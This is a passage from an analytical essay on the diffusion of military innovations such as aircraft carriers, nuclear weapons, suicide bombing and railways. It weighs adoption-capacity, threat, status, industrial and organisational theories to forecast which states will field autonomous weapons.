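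A navy has to reorganize to use carriers as mobile airfields. Crews have to launch, recover, refuel and rearm dozens of aircraft on a moving deck, in an order that leaves room for the next plane to land. The escorts exist to protect the carrier, and admirals who trained as gunners have to accept that aircraft may decide a battle before any gun is in range. In December 1941 Japan used six carriers together to attack Pearl Harbor, and five months later, in the Coral Sea, two fleets fought without their ships sighting each other. On the eve of the war the US Navy was far from dominating carrier warfare, according to *Passing the Baton*, but by the summer of 1945 its carrier fleet was bigger than all the others combined.

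Britain fell behind in carrier warfare for organisational reasons, but loyalty to the battleship was only one of them, so the usual account is a little hard on the British. The Royal Navy plainly knew that carriers could strike by November 1940, a year before Pearl Harbor, when 21 biplanes from a single British carrier crippled three Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto. It had fallen behind partly because the Royal Air Force controlled naval aircraft for most of the interwar period, which left the navy with few senior officers who had flown. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* likewise attributes the loss of Britain's early lead to its command structure and doctrine.

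Organisational age explains the adoption of carriers poorly. The measure counts both British and American age from the American War of Independence, because Britain lost it and the United States came into being. Both navies were therefore about 139 years old in 1922, when the Americans commissioned their first carrier. Japan's, counted from the Meiji Restoration of 1868, was 54. Age can explain why Japan moved faster than Britain but not why the United States did. That explanation has to come from the book's other indicators, especially how narrowly each navy defined its main task, and hindsight can easily bias that score.

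Several states tried and failed. Germany launched a carrier in 1938 but never finished it, and Italy had nearly completed one when it surrendered in 1943. The Soviet Union tried the longest. Its first carrier with aeroplanes, in 1975, flew small vertical-takeoff jets that could carry little. A larger ship followed at the end of 1990, with a ramp instead of catapults. The first Soviet carrier with catapults was scrapped half-built after the country collapsed. A review of Horowitz's book in the Emirati magazine *Al Jundi* stresses that the Soviet navy had money and experts, and attributes part of the failure to the organisational demands of running a dominant postwar navy.

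Soviet admirals had already chosen to rely on submarines and missiles to sink American carriers, so building their own carriers was never the first priority. The Soviet Union is difficult to code as having failed at either countering carriers or adopting them, because it was doing both at once.

China is better evidence, because it had money, a strong motive and an example to copy. It bought an unfinished Soviet carrier in 1998 and commissioned it in 2012. In 2018 Horowitz wrote that after two decades of work the Chinese navy was only just starting to build real competence in carrier operations. Its first carrier with catapults entered service in November 2025, 27 years after the 1998 purchase. Designing ships and aircraft took some of that time, but the navy spent much of the rest learning to fly from carriers.

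The number of states that have adopted carriers depends on what counts as adoption. By 2008 India and Brazil had bought second-hand British ships, and six countries were planning or building new ones, according to StrategyPage's *Naval Air* (2008). Fifteen navies flew aeroplanes from a carrier between 1918 and 2012, including those whose ships were borrowed or old. The book uses a much stricter definition. A reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies takes this to mean a very large carrier with a full group of escorts. On that reading, the United States is the only clear success, and France is excluded because its carrier is smaller, although it has catapults. The reviewer suggests measuring adoption by degree.

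The theory predicted that carriers would spread slowly and to few states, and they did so under either count. The length of the first-mover advantage is less certain, because a strict threshold automatically makes the American lead look longer. It is also unclear who the first mover was, which matters because the book uses the first mover as its benchmark for organisational demands. Larsen calls this benchmark flawed because the demands may fall over time. For carriers, the benchmark could be Britain, which built the ship, or Japan and the United States, which worked out how to use it, and the scores would differ.

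### Nuclear weapons

The United States used nuclear weapons first, in August 1945. They are very expensive to make, but a military that already has bombers can deliver them without changing much else. The number of possessors has grown like this:

| End of year | States with nuclear weapons | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 1 | United States |
| 1955 | 3 | Soviet Union, Britain |
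| 1965 | 5 | France, China |
| 1975 | 7 | Israel, India |
| 1989 | 9 | South Africa, Pakistan |
| 1995 | 8 | South Africa dismantled its weapons |
| 2006 | 9 | North Korea |

The dates for Israel, South Africa and Pakistan are estimates, and India's date is that of its 1974 test. The table omits Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet warheads on their soil for a few years but never controlled their use.

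The spread of nuclear weapons only partly fits what the theory predicts for an expensive innovation that is easy to absorb. As the theory would suggest, the two superpowers got the bomb first, followed by Britain and France. But China tested one in 1964 while most of its people were very poor, and North Korea did so with one of the poorest economies in the world. West Germany, Japan, Canada and Sweden could have afforded the bomb and do not have it. A state's determination to get the bomb and whether it was already protected seem to have mattered as well as its wealth.

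The timing of nuclear acquisition helps separate the effect of cost from that of politics. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, opened for signature in 1968. Six states had the bomb by then, about one new possessor every four years. Only four have acquired it since, about one every fifteen years, even though nuclear weapons were becoming cheaper to acquire. Some other factor must have outweighed the falling cost, although part of the slowdown may have occurred because the states with the strongest motives had already acquired the bomb.

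Alliances are one candidate, but they can both reduce a state's need for a weapon and make it easier to get. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) codes each potential nuclear state by the threat it faced, its power relative to its adversaries and its allies' protection. South Korea began a weapons programme in the 1970s and gave it up under American protection and pressure. But Britain and France both built bombs while they were American allies, and Horowitz notes that the alliance with the United States helped nuclear knowledge reach Britain.

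The treaty's own effect is harder to isolate. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, South Africa joined only after dismantling its weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before it tested. This apparently strong record may overstate the treaty's effect, because the states that found it easiest to sign were those that didn't want the bomb anyway. Better evidence comes from civilian nuclear programmes, which give a state much of the technical capacity for a weapon. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) argues that these programmes also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly. If this is right, a civilian programme can make a state less likely to build the bomb even though it makes the state more able to.

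The book's *Appendix 2. Nuclear Diffusion Survival Model* tests the nuclear case statistically. A survival model follows each state year by year until it acquires the weapon or the data end, and estimates how the state's characteristics change its chance of acquisition in any given year. The design suits the question because alliances and costs change over time. But only ten states have acquired nuclear weapons, so the model can estimate the effects of only one or two characteristics with any confidence. It can't reliably separate the effects of cost, threat, alliances and a treaty.

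### Suicide bombing

Horowitz dates the modern practice to Lebanon. Hezbollah carried out its first suicide bombing in November 1982, and the attack on the US Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983 made the tactic famous. Hezbollah ran the first campaign of suicide bombings, though it was not strictly the first group to use them. The bombs are cheap, but the tactic is hard for an organisation to adopt because it has to recruit people for certain death, train them differently and accept the steady loss of members.

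The tactic spread slowly at first. Five groups in Horowitz's data adopted it in the 1980s, seven in the 1990s and nearly all the rest between 2001 and mid-2006. Groups often learned it from one another in person. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians to Lebanon, most of them members of Hamas, and Hezbollah apparently trained some of them there. Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but it still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before it bombed two American embassies in 1998.

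Some well-established groups adopted suicide bombing late or not at all. The Provisional IRA forced drivers to deliver car bombs by threatening their families, but did not use its own members as suicide bombers. The Basque group ETA never used the tactic, and Fatah, the oldest of the main Palestinian factions, started only during the second intifada, years after Hamas. The Colombian FARC reportedly tried and failed, though in the CNAS interview Horowitz mentioned two scholars who believe it succeeded once.

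Horowitz's statistical test covers 233 groups from 1968 to July 2006, all of which had attacked more than once and killed at least one person. He used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and measured organisational capital by a group's age. After he controlled for motives, region and links to al-Qaeda, each extra year of age was associated with about 5% lower odds of adopting suicide bombing. Religious groups and groups with ties to al-Qaeda were more likely to adopt it. Nationalist groups were not, which counts against the view that foreign occupation drives the tactic.

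He then let the effect of age differ between religious and other groups, and found almost all of it among the religious ones. Their estimated probability of adoption was 50–60% in the first five years, 27% at fifteen years and 15% at twenty-two. For other groups it never exceeded 7.5%, and age made no significant difference. He measured every group's age as of 2006, so a fifteen-year-old group is one founded in 1991.

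The theory does not easily explain that split. If layers of command make old organisations rigid, they should do so in a Marxist group as well as an Islamist one. Horowitz attributes the split to secular groups lacking the networks through which the know-how spread. There may also be too few secular adopters, about ten, to show an effect.

### Could they not, or did they not want to?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the same groups in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that the case does not support the theory. They objected to the way Horowitz measured age and offered a different explanation. They argued that groups turn to suicide bombing when their enemy is too well protected for ordinary attacks, so a group with a weaker enemy has little reason to adopt it.

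They measured that incentive by the number of armoured vehicles the enemy state had per hundred soldiers. Groups facing more mechanised armies were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. With this measure in the model, Horowitz's age variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine versions. By their classification, about 65% of suicide attacks hit security targets such as bases and police stations, 12% hit political targets and 23% hit civilians, so roughly three-quarters hit places that were probably guarded.

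In his 2015 reply, Horowitz said that the number of tanks a state has is a poor guide to how well it protects its police stations, and that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed sites. He pointed to Hamas's attacks on Israeli buses, which nobody had hardened. The vehicle data also stop in 2001, before the years with the most suicide attacks. He reran his own model with a different measure of the groups' age and without groups that had disbanded before 1987.

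In their rejoinder, Gilli and Gilli conceded that the measure was imperfect but noted that Horowitz had offered no better one. They argued that random error in it should have hidden a relationship rather than created one. They had left out the later data on purpose, because states bought more equipment in response to suicide attacks. To guard against the same problem in the earlier data, they also tested vehicle numbers from 1981, before the tactic appeared, and the result held when they controlled for national income. Horowitz's new tests, they added, still could not separate the flexibility of young groups from the effects of September 2001.

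Their explanation has weaknesses too. Every group that fights the same state gets the same vehicle score, so the measure may partly reflect something else about a few conflicts, such as those involving Israel. The target figures count attacks, so prolific groups dominate them. The Tamil Tigers alone carried out 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003, nearly as many as all the groups in the Middle East combined. Braun and Genkin (2014), in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings*, offer another rival explanation, attributing part of the pattern to how collectivist a group's culture is.

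On balance, the Gillis have the better argument about the regression. It shows that recently founded religious groups were more likely to use suicide bombing, but not that older groups were unable to. The individual histories don't settle the matter either. IRA documents list the safety of its own volunteers among the criteria for a successful operation. Horowitz reads this as evidence that the organisation was stuck in its methods, but it could equally mean that its members did not want to die. Fatah is a better comparison because it shared an enemy and a population with Hamas. But in the 1990s Fatah was also negotiating with Israel and running the Palestinian Authority, so it differed from Hamas in its incentives as well as its age.

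The evidence about know-how is the strongest. Al-Qaeda wanted to adopt suicide bombing and had the money, but it still needed teachers. This supports the claim that capacity matters, though a few months of instruction seem to have supplied the missing know-how. The Gillis do not deny that organisational obstacles slow the spread of other innovations.

### Railways

Railways, which are not among the book's four cases, show how commercial demand can fund a technology that armies also use. Britain opened the first intercity line with steam trains in 1830, and by 1840 France, Belgium, Prussia, Austria and Russia all had passenger railways. Railways cost enormous sums to build, but their main purpose was to carry goods and passengers, so armies got the use of a network they could never have afforded themselves. Horowitz argues that this commercial demand made it hard for any country to keep an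 advantage in railways.

Railway tracks spread in about ten years, but the way of fighting that used them took about forty. The Prussian army was the first to combine railways with rifles and the telegraph to gather and move large forces quickly. In 1866 it used five lines to bring its troops up against Austria, which had one main line to the front. France had an excellent network in 1870 but still mobilised in confusion, with reservists travelling across the country to find their regiments. Prussia's victories in both wars led other armies to reorganise along Prussian lines in the following decade.

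### How fast each innovation spread

One way to compare these cases is by how long each innovation took to reach its fifth adopter. For railways and carriers, there are separate figures for adopting the equipment and adopting the practice.

| Innovation | Money and organisational change | Predicted speed | First use | Fifth adopter | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, as equipment | Low for armies, low | Fast | 1830 | 1835, after 5 years | Europe's main powers by 1840 |
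| Railways, as a way of fighting | Low for armies, high | Medium | 1866 | 1870s | Main continental armies by about 1880 |
| Dreadnoughts | Medium, medium | Intermediate | 1906 | 1912, after 6 years | 9 navies by August 1914 |
| Suicide bombing | Low, high | Medium | 1982 | 1989, after 7 years | 41 of 233 groups by mid-2006 |
| Nuclear weapons | High, low | Medium | 1945 | 1964, after 19 years | 9 states in 2006 |
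| Carriers, as ships | High, lower than for carrier warfare | Medium to slow | 1918 | 1946, after 28 years | 15 navies by 2012 |
| Carrier warfare | High, high | Slow | 1941 | Not reached on a strict count | Japan, the United States and Britain by 1945 |

The railway scores and the separate score for carriers as ships extend Horowitz's method to cases he did not score. The order roughly matches the theory, with the cheapest equipment first and carrier warfare last. But nuclear weapons and suicide bombing, both labelled "medium", differ almost threefold. The groups of potential adopters are also not comparable, because five terrorist groups out of hundreds is a smaller share than five of the few dozen navies in 1912.

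The agreement is also weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Among the book's four cases, the theory makes only one firm prediction about relative speed, that carriers will be slowest. If the order were random, that prediction would be right one time in four.

Horowitz selected the cases to vary in their demands, which is much better than choosing those where the theory was known to work. But no combination of scores has more than one case, so the effect of the scores can't be separated from the effect of other features peculiar to that case. Nuclear weapons, for instance, are uniquely destructive and the subject of a global treaty. The only case that is cheap and disruptive involves terrorist groups, which, unlike states, have no parliaments, procurement offices or peacetime. None of the four cases is both cheap and easy for an organization to adopt.

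A deeper problem is that all four innovations succeeded. Scholars call an innovation major after it has changed how leading militaries fight, which excludes promising ones that failed. Germany bombed London with rigid airships in 1915, and Britain and the United States built their own after the war. By 1940 every military had given them up. An observer in 1918 could have given airships and carriers similar scores, since both were expensive and needed new crews, bases and tactics, and could not have told from those scores which one was worth adopting.

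The cases therefore support the claim that an innovation that proves its worth will probably still spread slowly if it requires a lot of reorganisation, even among states that can afford it. China's 27 years are the best single piece of evidence for this. Four cases cannot show how much the need to reorganise slows the spread, or how often states abandon an innovation before anyone knows whether it works.

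## Weighing capacity against threat, status, norms and industrial skill

China's slow progress with carriers fits other theories as well as adoption-capacity theory. China bought its unfinished Soviet carrier two years after the United States had sent two carrier groups towards Taiwan, so fear of a rival may have started the programme. China may also have wanted a carrier because people expect a great power to own one. Part of the delay arose because its shipyards and engine makers had never built anything comparable. Scholars have developed each of these explanations into a theory, and the theories disagree about which states will field autonomous weapons first.

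### States under threat copy what wins

Kenneth Waltz's neorealism starts from the fact that no government stands above states. Each state must therefore protect itself, and one that fights by outdated methods risks defeat. Waltz expects states to copy methods "contrived by the country of greatest capability and ingenuity" (quoted in Pretorius 2008, *The Security Imaginary*). In the theory, only a lack of information or resources slows this copying.

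Resende-Santos (2007), in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, extended this into an account of why states imitate one another's armies, and applied it to Argentina, Brazil and Chile. Chile had taken territory from Peru and Bolivia in a war that ended in the early 1880s, and both wanted it back. In 1885 Chile hired a German officer, Emil Körner, to remake its army. Argentina, which had a border dispute with Chile, brought in German instructors about fifteen years later. Brazil sent officers to train in Germany, then hired a French mission in 1919, after Germany had lost the First World War. As the theory predicts, the order of adoption followed the rivalries, and Brazil switched to instructors from the winning side.

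Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, points out that states do not always copy leading states promptly or in the same way, and that some respond to a threat by inventing a counter. He argues that vulnerability gives a state the incentive to act, while its ability to extract resources from its society shapes what it does. Russia attempted military reforms in 1992, 1997 and 2003 without changing much, then carried out its largest reform in ninety years from 2008. Dall'Agnol (2022), in *From Offsetting to Emulation*, uses external threat and state capacity to explain why the fourth attempt worked.

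This version is close to Horowitz's theory, but it uses threat to explain demand, which he leaves out. The remaining difference is that Taliaferro uses "capacity" to mean mainly the power to raise resources, whereas Horowitz also includes whether officers will accept a new way of fighting.

The threat theory predicts that states with an armed rival nearby will acquire autonomous weapons first, even if they are poor, while safe states will wait. It also predicts that threatened states will choose whatever type has most recently worked in a war, and that a purchase by one rival will make the other more likely to buy.

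A forecaster needs a measure of threat that does not depend on what governments say. Pretorius criticises a study of Singapore for treating the country's investment in advanced technology as forced by its geography and neighbours. She asks how far the American model of a modern military shaped its leaders' view of the danger and the remedy. A coder who measures threat by counting alarming speeches will also pick up that influence. Recent clashes and territorial claims are better evidence, although governments also choose which claims to press.

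### States copy what a modern military is supposed to own

When Namibia became independent in 1990, it created a flag and an army of a little over a thousand soldiers. The army could not have stopped South Africa, its most powerful neighbour. Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman use this example in a chapter of Katzenstein's *The Culture of National Security* (1996) to argue that weapons spread partly because of what they symbolise. Governments share an idea of a proper state that includes a modern military with advanced equipment.

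Eyre and Suchman distinguish two ways governments make decisions. A government can act on consequences, comparing its options and picking the one that best serves its goals. It can also act on obligation, doing what a country in its position is expected to do. The second kind of decision can produce very similar arsenals in countries with very different enemies.

Eyre and Suchman start with the arms trade of the late Cold War. Between 1973 and 1989, arms imports by developing countries rose by 1,755 per cent, and by the mid-1990s more than seventy of those countries had advanced supersonic fighters. Observers noticed that many governments bought the most sophisticated model available when a cheaper one would have served equally well and been easier for their forces to absorb. This is suggestive, but the superpowers were also arming their clients in those years, and officers who want better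 aircraft have influence over budgets. Eyre and Suchman list both as rival explanations.

Theo Farrell's work on Ireland offers a clearer case. The Irish had won independence in 1921 through a guerrilla war against Britain, which remained the most likely invader. Guerrilla war was cheap and had just worked, but the new army's officers organised a small conventional force along British lines. The government never funded it properly, and Britain would have beaten it quickly. Waltz's theory can explain why the officers took Britain as a model, since it was the strongest power they knew. It explains less well why a poor state copied a force it could not afford and gave up a method that suited it. Farrell argues that the officers had absorbed an international standard of what professional soldiers do.

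Similarity between two militaries is therefore weak evidence for either theory. In a later study, *Military adaptation and organisational convergence in war*, Farrell found that even the Taliban and the British Army grew more alike while fighting each other in Afghanistan. He starts from organisation theory, which predicts that both competition and normative pressure push organisations to become more similar.

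Autonomy makes a poor status symbol because spectators cannot see it. If status drives adoption, governments should prefer a large unmanned jet that can fly over a parade to a software update for a stored munition. They should also announce autonomy more often than they train with it, and many should stop at the "owned" stage, as Turkmenistan seems to have done with its TB2s. Montgomery (2020), in *Double or Nothing?*, expects competitors to mimic new American technologies partly because they look legitimate and modern. Norms can also slow adoption. If respected militaries came to regard machines that select human targets as shameful, the same wish to look like a proper state would discourage other states from adopting them.

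The weakness of status explanations is that scholars tend to use them when no other explanation fits. Eyre and Suchman complain about this habit themselves. Johnson and Shreve (2023), in *Status Inconsistency in Non-Democratic Regimes and the Import of Major Weapon Systems*, observe that states regularly import major weapons they do not need for their security. But outsiders are judging that need, and a bribe or a discount could explain the same purchase. The remedy is to rank weapons by visibility and prestige before looking at who bought them.

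### Some weapons are hard to build and hard to support

Threat and status concern why a government wants a weapon. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that many governments would fail to get a working drone force however much they wanted one. They describe two obstacles. To produce an advanced weapon, a country needs laboratories, test sites, factories and experience that it cannot easily borrow from other industries. It also needs organisations and infrastructure to use the weapon, which are expensive to build.

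The study tested these claims on loitering munitions, surveillance drones and unmanned combat aircraft. It found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them.

The United States and Britain both struggled with loitering munitions. Johansen and Kruck (2025) recount in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that the United States abandoned LOCAAS, one of the first attempts at a fully autonomous loitering munition. Britain developed a loitering munition called Fire Shadow for use in Afghanistan but never sent it there.

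Surveillance drone programmes ran into similar trouble. From the late 1990s France funded several programmes to match American and Israeli aircraft, sometimes with Israeli partners, and all of them failed. France gave up in 2013 and bought American Reapers, according to The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), also by the Gillis. That year Germany cancelled its Euro Hawk, after spending more than half a billion euros, because it could not get permission to fly the aircraft in ordinary European airspace. The United States abandoned J-UCAS, a joint Air Force and Navy programme for combat drones, after it fell short of its goals.

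A state that buys drones also needs skilled staff, satellites and experience to use them well. Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, put the ground staff for a single high-end drone such as the Reaper at 300 to 600 skilled people. Most countries also lack the communications satellites needed to control a drone much more than 100 kilometres away. Israel had flown drones since the 1970s, but according to Gilli and Gilli, its forces learned to exploit them fully only after performing poorly against Hezbollah in 2006. They compare counting a country's drones without considering this support to counting its trains in the early twentieth century without asking how much track it had.

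The argument has held up unevenly. In May 2016 the Gillis wrote that Turkey had failed to produce its own version of the Predator, the American drone that preceded the Reaper. By the end of that year Turkey was striking targets with the TB2, which it later exported widely. The TB2 is lighter than a Predator, and early models stayed within radio range of their ground station. Turkey had succeeded by building a less demanding aircraft, an approach that is easy to miss when studying the most capable ones. The American and European failures are also ambiguous, because these countries had good manned aircraft to fall back on if they cancelled a disappointing drone. A state with no alternative might have kept going.

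### Why copying has become harder

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, ask whether a rising power can still catch up by imitation. They compare Imperial Germany, which matched the Dreadnought within a few years, with China, which has tried to match American stealth fighters. China had more difficulty, despite advantages that Germany lacked, including foreign investment, a vast trade in components and cyber-espionage. They attribute this to an exponential rise in the complexity of weapons.

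Complexity matters because it creates more ways to fail. In Gady's interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli says, for example, that impurities in a turbine blade, a small error in the diameter of a cooling hole or too much chloroform in the water used to rinse a weld can each ruin an aircraft. Stolen drawings may be out of date and rarely show how to avoid such faults. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers and machinists learned it through practice and never wrote it down. It is also spread over thousands of people, so hiring one of them achieves little. Even perfect components can fail when combined, for instance when two adjacent metals corrode each other.

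Mauro Gilli said in the same interview that the most common objection from political scientists was that a determined government will find a way. He gave China's jet engines as a counterexample. China had worked on the relevant type of engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. If he is right, the first mover's lead in complex weapons may be growing, as The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) observed.

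The engine example is out of date, because China has since put its J-20 stealth fighter into mass production with Chinese engines. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to the absorption of foreign technology, though it agrees that advanced technology is hard to copy. ITIF's *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* (2024) judged that China already led in some industries and would probably equal or surpass Western firms in many others within about a decade. Complexity delayed China by decades but did not stop it, though a smaller economy could not have paid for so many failures.

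How far this applies to autonomous weapons depends on how much failure the buyer can tolerate. The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. A loitering munition flies once and carries nobody, so if one in ten fails, the army can launch extra to compensate. Autonomy may also remove some of the supporting infrastructure, since a munition that picks its own target needs no satellite link and no analysts watching its video.

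The Gillis' theory therefore implies that cheap, expendable weapons should spread widely, although many will work badly against a competent defender. It also implies that autonomous combat aircraft that survive in defended airspace should remain with the few states that already build good fighters and any allies they agree to supply.

### Technologies that change everything slowly

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that AI should be treated as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, and not as a weapon. Such a technology keeps improving, comes to be used almost everywhere and brings its full benefits only after other technologies and working methods have changed around it. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. Industrial dynamos dated from the 1870s, but the large gains came only in the 1920s, after factories had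 given each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings.

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply this to armed forces. They expect the military effects to come from many applications, most of them mundane, and from factories that the technology makes more productive. Their main prediction, the industrial dependency hypothesis, is that the gains will go to militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. A military needs a broad supply of ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant ones, because engineers have to adapt the technology to radios, gun sights, repair shops and payrolls.

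They test the hypothesis on Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. Russia's military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and became the country's largest purchaser of electricity. It had good electric mines, but Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts, so its successes did not spread. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only twenty-five telephones. The Germans listened to Russian orders sent without proper encryption and captured about 100,000 men.

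Ding and Dafoe conclude that general backwardness, such as poverty or officers' dislike of new technology, cannot explain Russia's gap in electrification. They compare it with submarines, which appeared in the same period but have few non-military uses. Russia did much better with these. It had eighteen diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best of its designs equalled foreign ones.

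Ding and Dafoe's comparison of the Russian army's communications at Tannenberg with the navy's submarines is clever but incomplete. A few hundred skilled sailors can run a submarine fleet, while an army of millions needs literate signallers in every division, so poverty would limit the army's use of telephones more than the navy's use of submarines. The two services may also have differed in their attitude to technology. Ding and Dafoe do mention that the navy had trouble with wireless too, because it depended on German sets, and they acknowledge that one case cannot support a general law.

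Horowitz and Ding draw opposite conclusions from private firms' lead in AI. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that commercial AI would probably spread faster to militaries around the world and make a lead harder to keep. He allowed for exceptions if the most important uses were purely military or the computing power was too expensive. In a talk summarised by NSI (2020), he described both possibilities, a future in which fast followers catch up and one in which a leader might lock in its advantage. Ding and Dafoe think followers will acquire the technology without getting the benefit, as Russia did with electricity.

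The theories disagree partly because they measure different things. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is applied to one innovation and one military at a time. Ding and Dafoe consider hundreds of applications together and place the decisive capacity in the civilian economy. A country with a young, adaptable army but few software engineers would rate well under Horowitz's theory and badly under Ding and Dafoe's.

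The theories need not conflict over a single application. After the French used searchlights against the Prussians in 1870, other militaries quickly acquired them, though electrification as a whole took decades. Autonomous munitions could follow the same pattern. Many states might field one soon, but only those with a large pool of engineers would keep retraining its software as enemies changed their camouflage and link it to their other military systems.

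Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects could arrive around the 2050s. They count from the deep-learning advances of the early 2010s, and they cite evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have produced benefits faster. AI may also take less time than electricity did because AI models can write and test software, and so can supply some of the engineering skill that the theory treats as scarce.

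### Officers with something to lose

All these theories treat states as the actors, but particular officers decide what to buy and how to use it. The US Navy could have had radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Captains had commanded independently at sea, and radio let superiors ashore give them orders. According to Ding and Dafoe, senior officers saw it as a direct threat to their authority. Overcoming their resistance took a world war, several acts of Congress and presidential orders. Some officers also misjudged radio's value. Bradley Fiske, who did more than almost anyone to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that it had "no military usefulness whatever".

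Autonomous weapons threaten some officers' careers much more than others. A loitering munition lets an infantry battalion strike distant targets itself without threatening any infantryman's career. An autonomous fighter competes with pilots, who run most air forces. Internal politics should therefore favour autonomy in jobs that no powerful group values, and aircraft that assist pilots over aircraft that replace them.

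The US Navy's UCLASS programme looks like an example of such resistance. It began as a plan for a semi-autonomous combat drone with a large payload. The Navy repeatedly changed the requirements, reduced the drone's ability to strike, and finally chose an unmanned tanker that refuels manned fighters. That outcome suited pilots well, but the case is only suggestive, because the Navy did need tankers and requirements often change in programmes that threaten nobody. Evidence of resistance should come from who argued for what, and when, because the outcome alone has too many possible explanations.

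Internal politics can also speed up adoption. A service that wants a new mission has reason to exaggerate a weapon's promise, and a coalition of officers, firms and legislators can push through a purchase that no threat justifies. A forecaster should look for groups that would gain from adoption as well as those that would lose.

### Governments that depend on private firms

Even a military that wants autonomous weapons may not control the people who build the technology. *System on System Competition in Defense Innovation* describes the Pentagon as in some respects just one of dozens of large developers of technology with both civilian and military uses, with little special influence. In 2018 Google declined to renew a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone video after thousands of its employees protested.

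Johansen and Kruck attribute the resulting policies to a trade-off between competence and control. Firms innovate best when the government leaves them alone, but they may then neglect what the military needs or sell to a rival. Tight rules reduce those risks but also limit what firms can contribute. They argue that whether a government favours competence or control depends on how fast the technology is changing and how strong its foreign competitors are. They trace this in American policy on autonomous weapons.

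| Period | Technological change | Competition with China | Main American approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Develop expertise jointly with firms |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Leave firms free, with voluntary guidelines |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | Build expertise inside the government |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Buy much more from firms, under binding rules and export bans |

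Every approach had problems. During the second period the Army relied on Boeing to manage Future Combat Systems, a network of manned and unmanned vehicles, but struggled to oversee a contractor with more of the relevant skills than it had. The Army eventually cancelled the programme. When the Pentagon tried to build its own expertise, it met resistance from staff and lost talented people to the private sector.

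Johansen and Kruck's coding of the two causes is open to question. They rate technological change in the mid to late 2010s as moderate, partly because the number of AI patents had levelled off. But Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. If change was already strong by then, Johansen and Kruck's theory should have predicted binding rules several years earlier.

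Their trade-off still adds something adoption-capacity theory lacks, since a rich and flexible military can depend on a company that refuses a contract. They expect similar patterns in Britain, India and Israel, and some version of the trade-off in China. States with no strong AI firms face a simpler problem, because they have little to control at home and depend on what foreign suppliers and those suppliers' governments will let them have.

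### What would separate the theories

Several of these theories can be right at once, because they explain different steps. Threat and status affect which governments try to get a weapon, industrial skill affects which can build it, and organisational capital affects which can turn it into trained units. On present evidence, a forecaster should use threat to estimate which states will try and capacity to estimate which will succeed, and use status mainly to predict which will buy weapons but never field them. The industrial theories deserve most weight in forecasts of which states can field complex aircraft or keep software up to date in a long war.

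The cases most worth watching are those where the theories conflict. A rich, safe state that fields autonomous weapons early would count against the threat theory, but it would not by itself support adoption-capacity theory, which leaves out motives. The last column of the table therefore lists what a researcher should check before drawing a conclusion.

| Observation | Supports | Counts against | Check first |
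|---|---|---|---|
| A rich, unthreatened state fields autonomous weapons early | Status, or pressure from domestic firms and officers | Threat as the main cause | Whether it was preparing to fight abroad or help an ally |
| A poor, threatened state tries and fails | Adoption capacity or industrial limits | Threat as a sufficient cause | Whether the weapons failed or the units did |
| A poor, threatened state imports them and has trained units within two years | Threat, with low demands on the buyer | Large infrastructural barriers | Whether foreign contractors operate them |
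| A state parades autonomous aircraft but never exercises with them | Status | Threat | Whether it trains in secret |
| Countries with very different enemies buy the same model soon after a leading military does | Norms | Threats specific to each country | Whether one supplier offered them all a discount |
| A state steals or buys a full set of designs and still needs fifteen years to build the weapon | Industrial limits | Easy imitation | Whether it gave the project steady funding |
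| A flexible military with little AI industry at home keeps its weapons' software current through a long war | Adoption capacity | Industrial dependency | Whether an ally's engineers do the work |
| A country with many AI engineers and an old, rigid military lags behind poorer rivals | Adoption capacity | Industrial dependency as a sufficient cause | Whether it felt any threat, and whether its firms refused to help |
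| An air force buys autonomous munitions but cancels an autonomous fighter that passed its tests | Resistance by pilots | Cost and technical difficulty as the main obstacles | Who argued for cancellation, and what replaced the aircraft |

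## Using the spread of armed drones as the closest comparison

A forecaster can use armed drones to make some of those checks on dozens of states at once. More than fifty states now have armed drones, and most got them in the past ten years. By comparison, only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, and only a few navies have mastered carrier warfare. The adopters of armed drones are governments, unlike the groups that took up suicide bombing. Turkey and Israel, two of the main sellers, also export loitering munitions, often to the same defence ministries.

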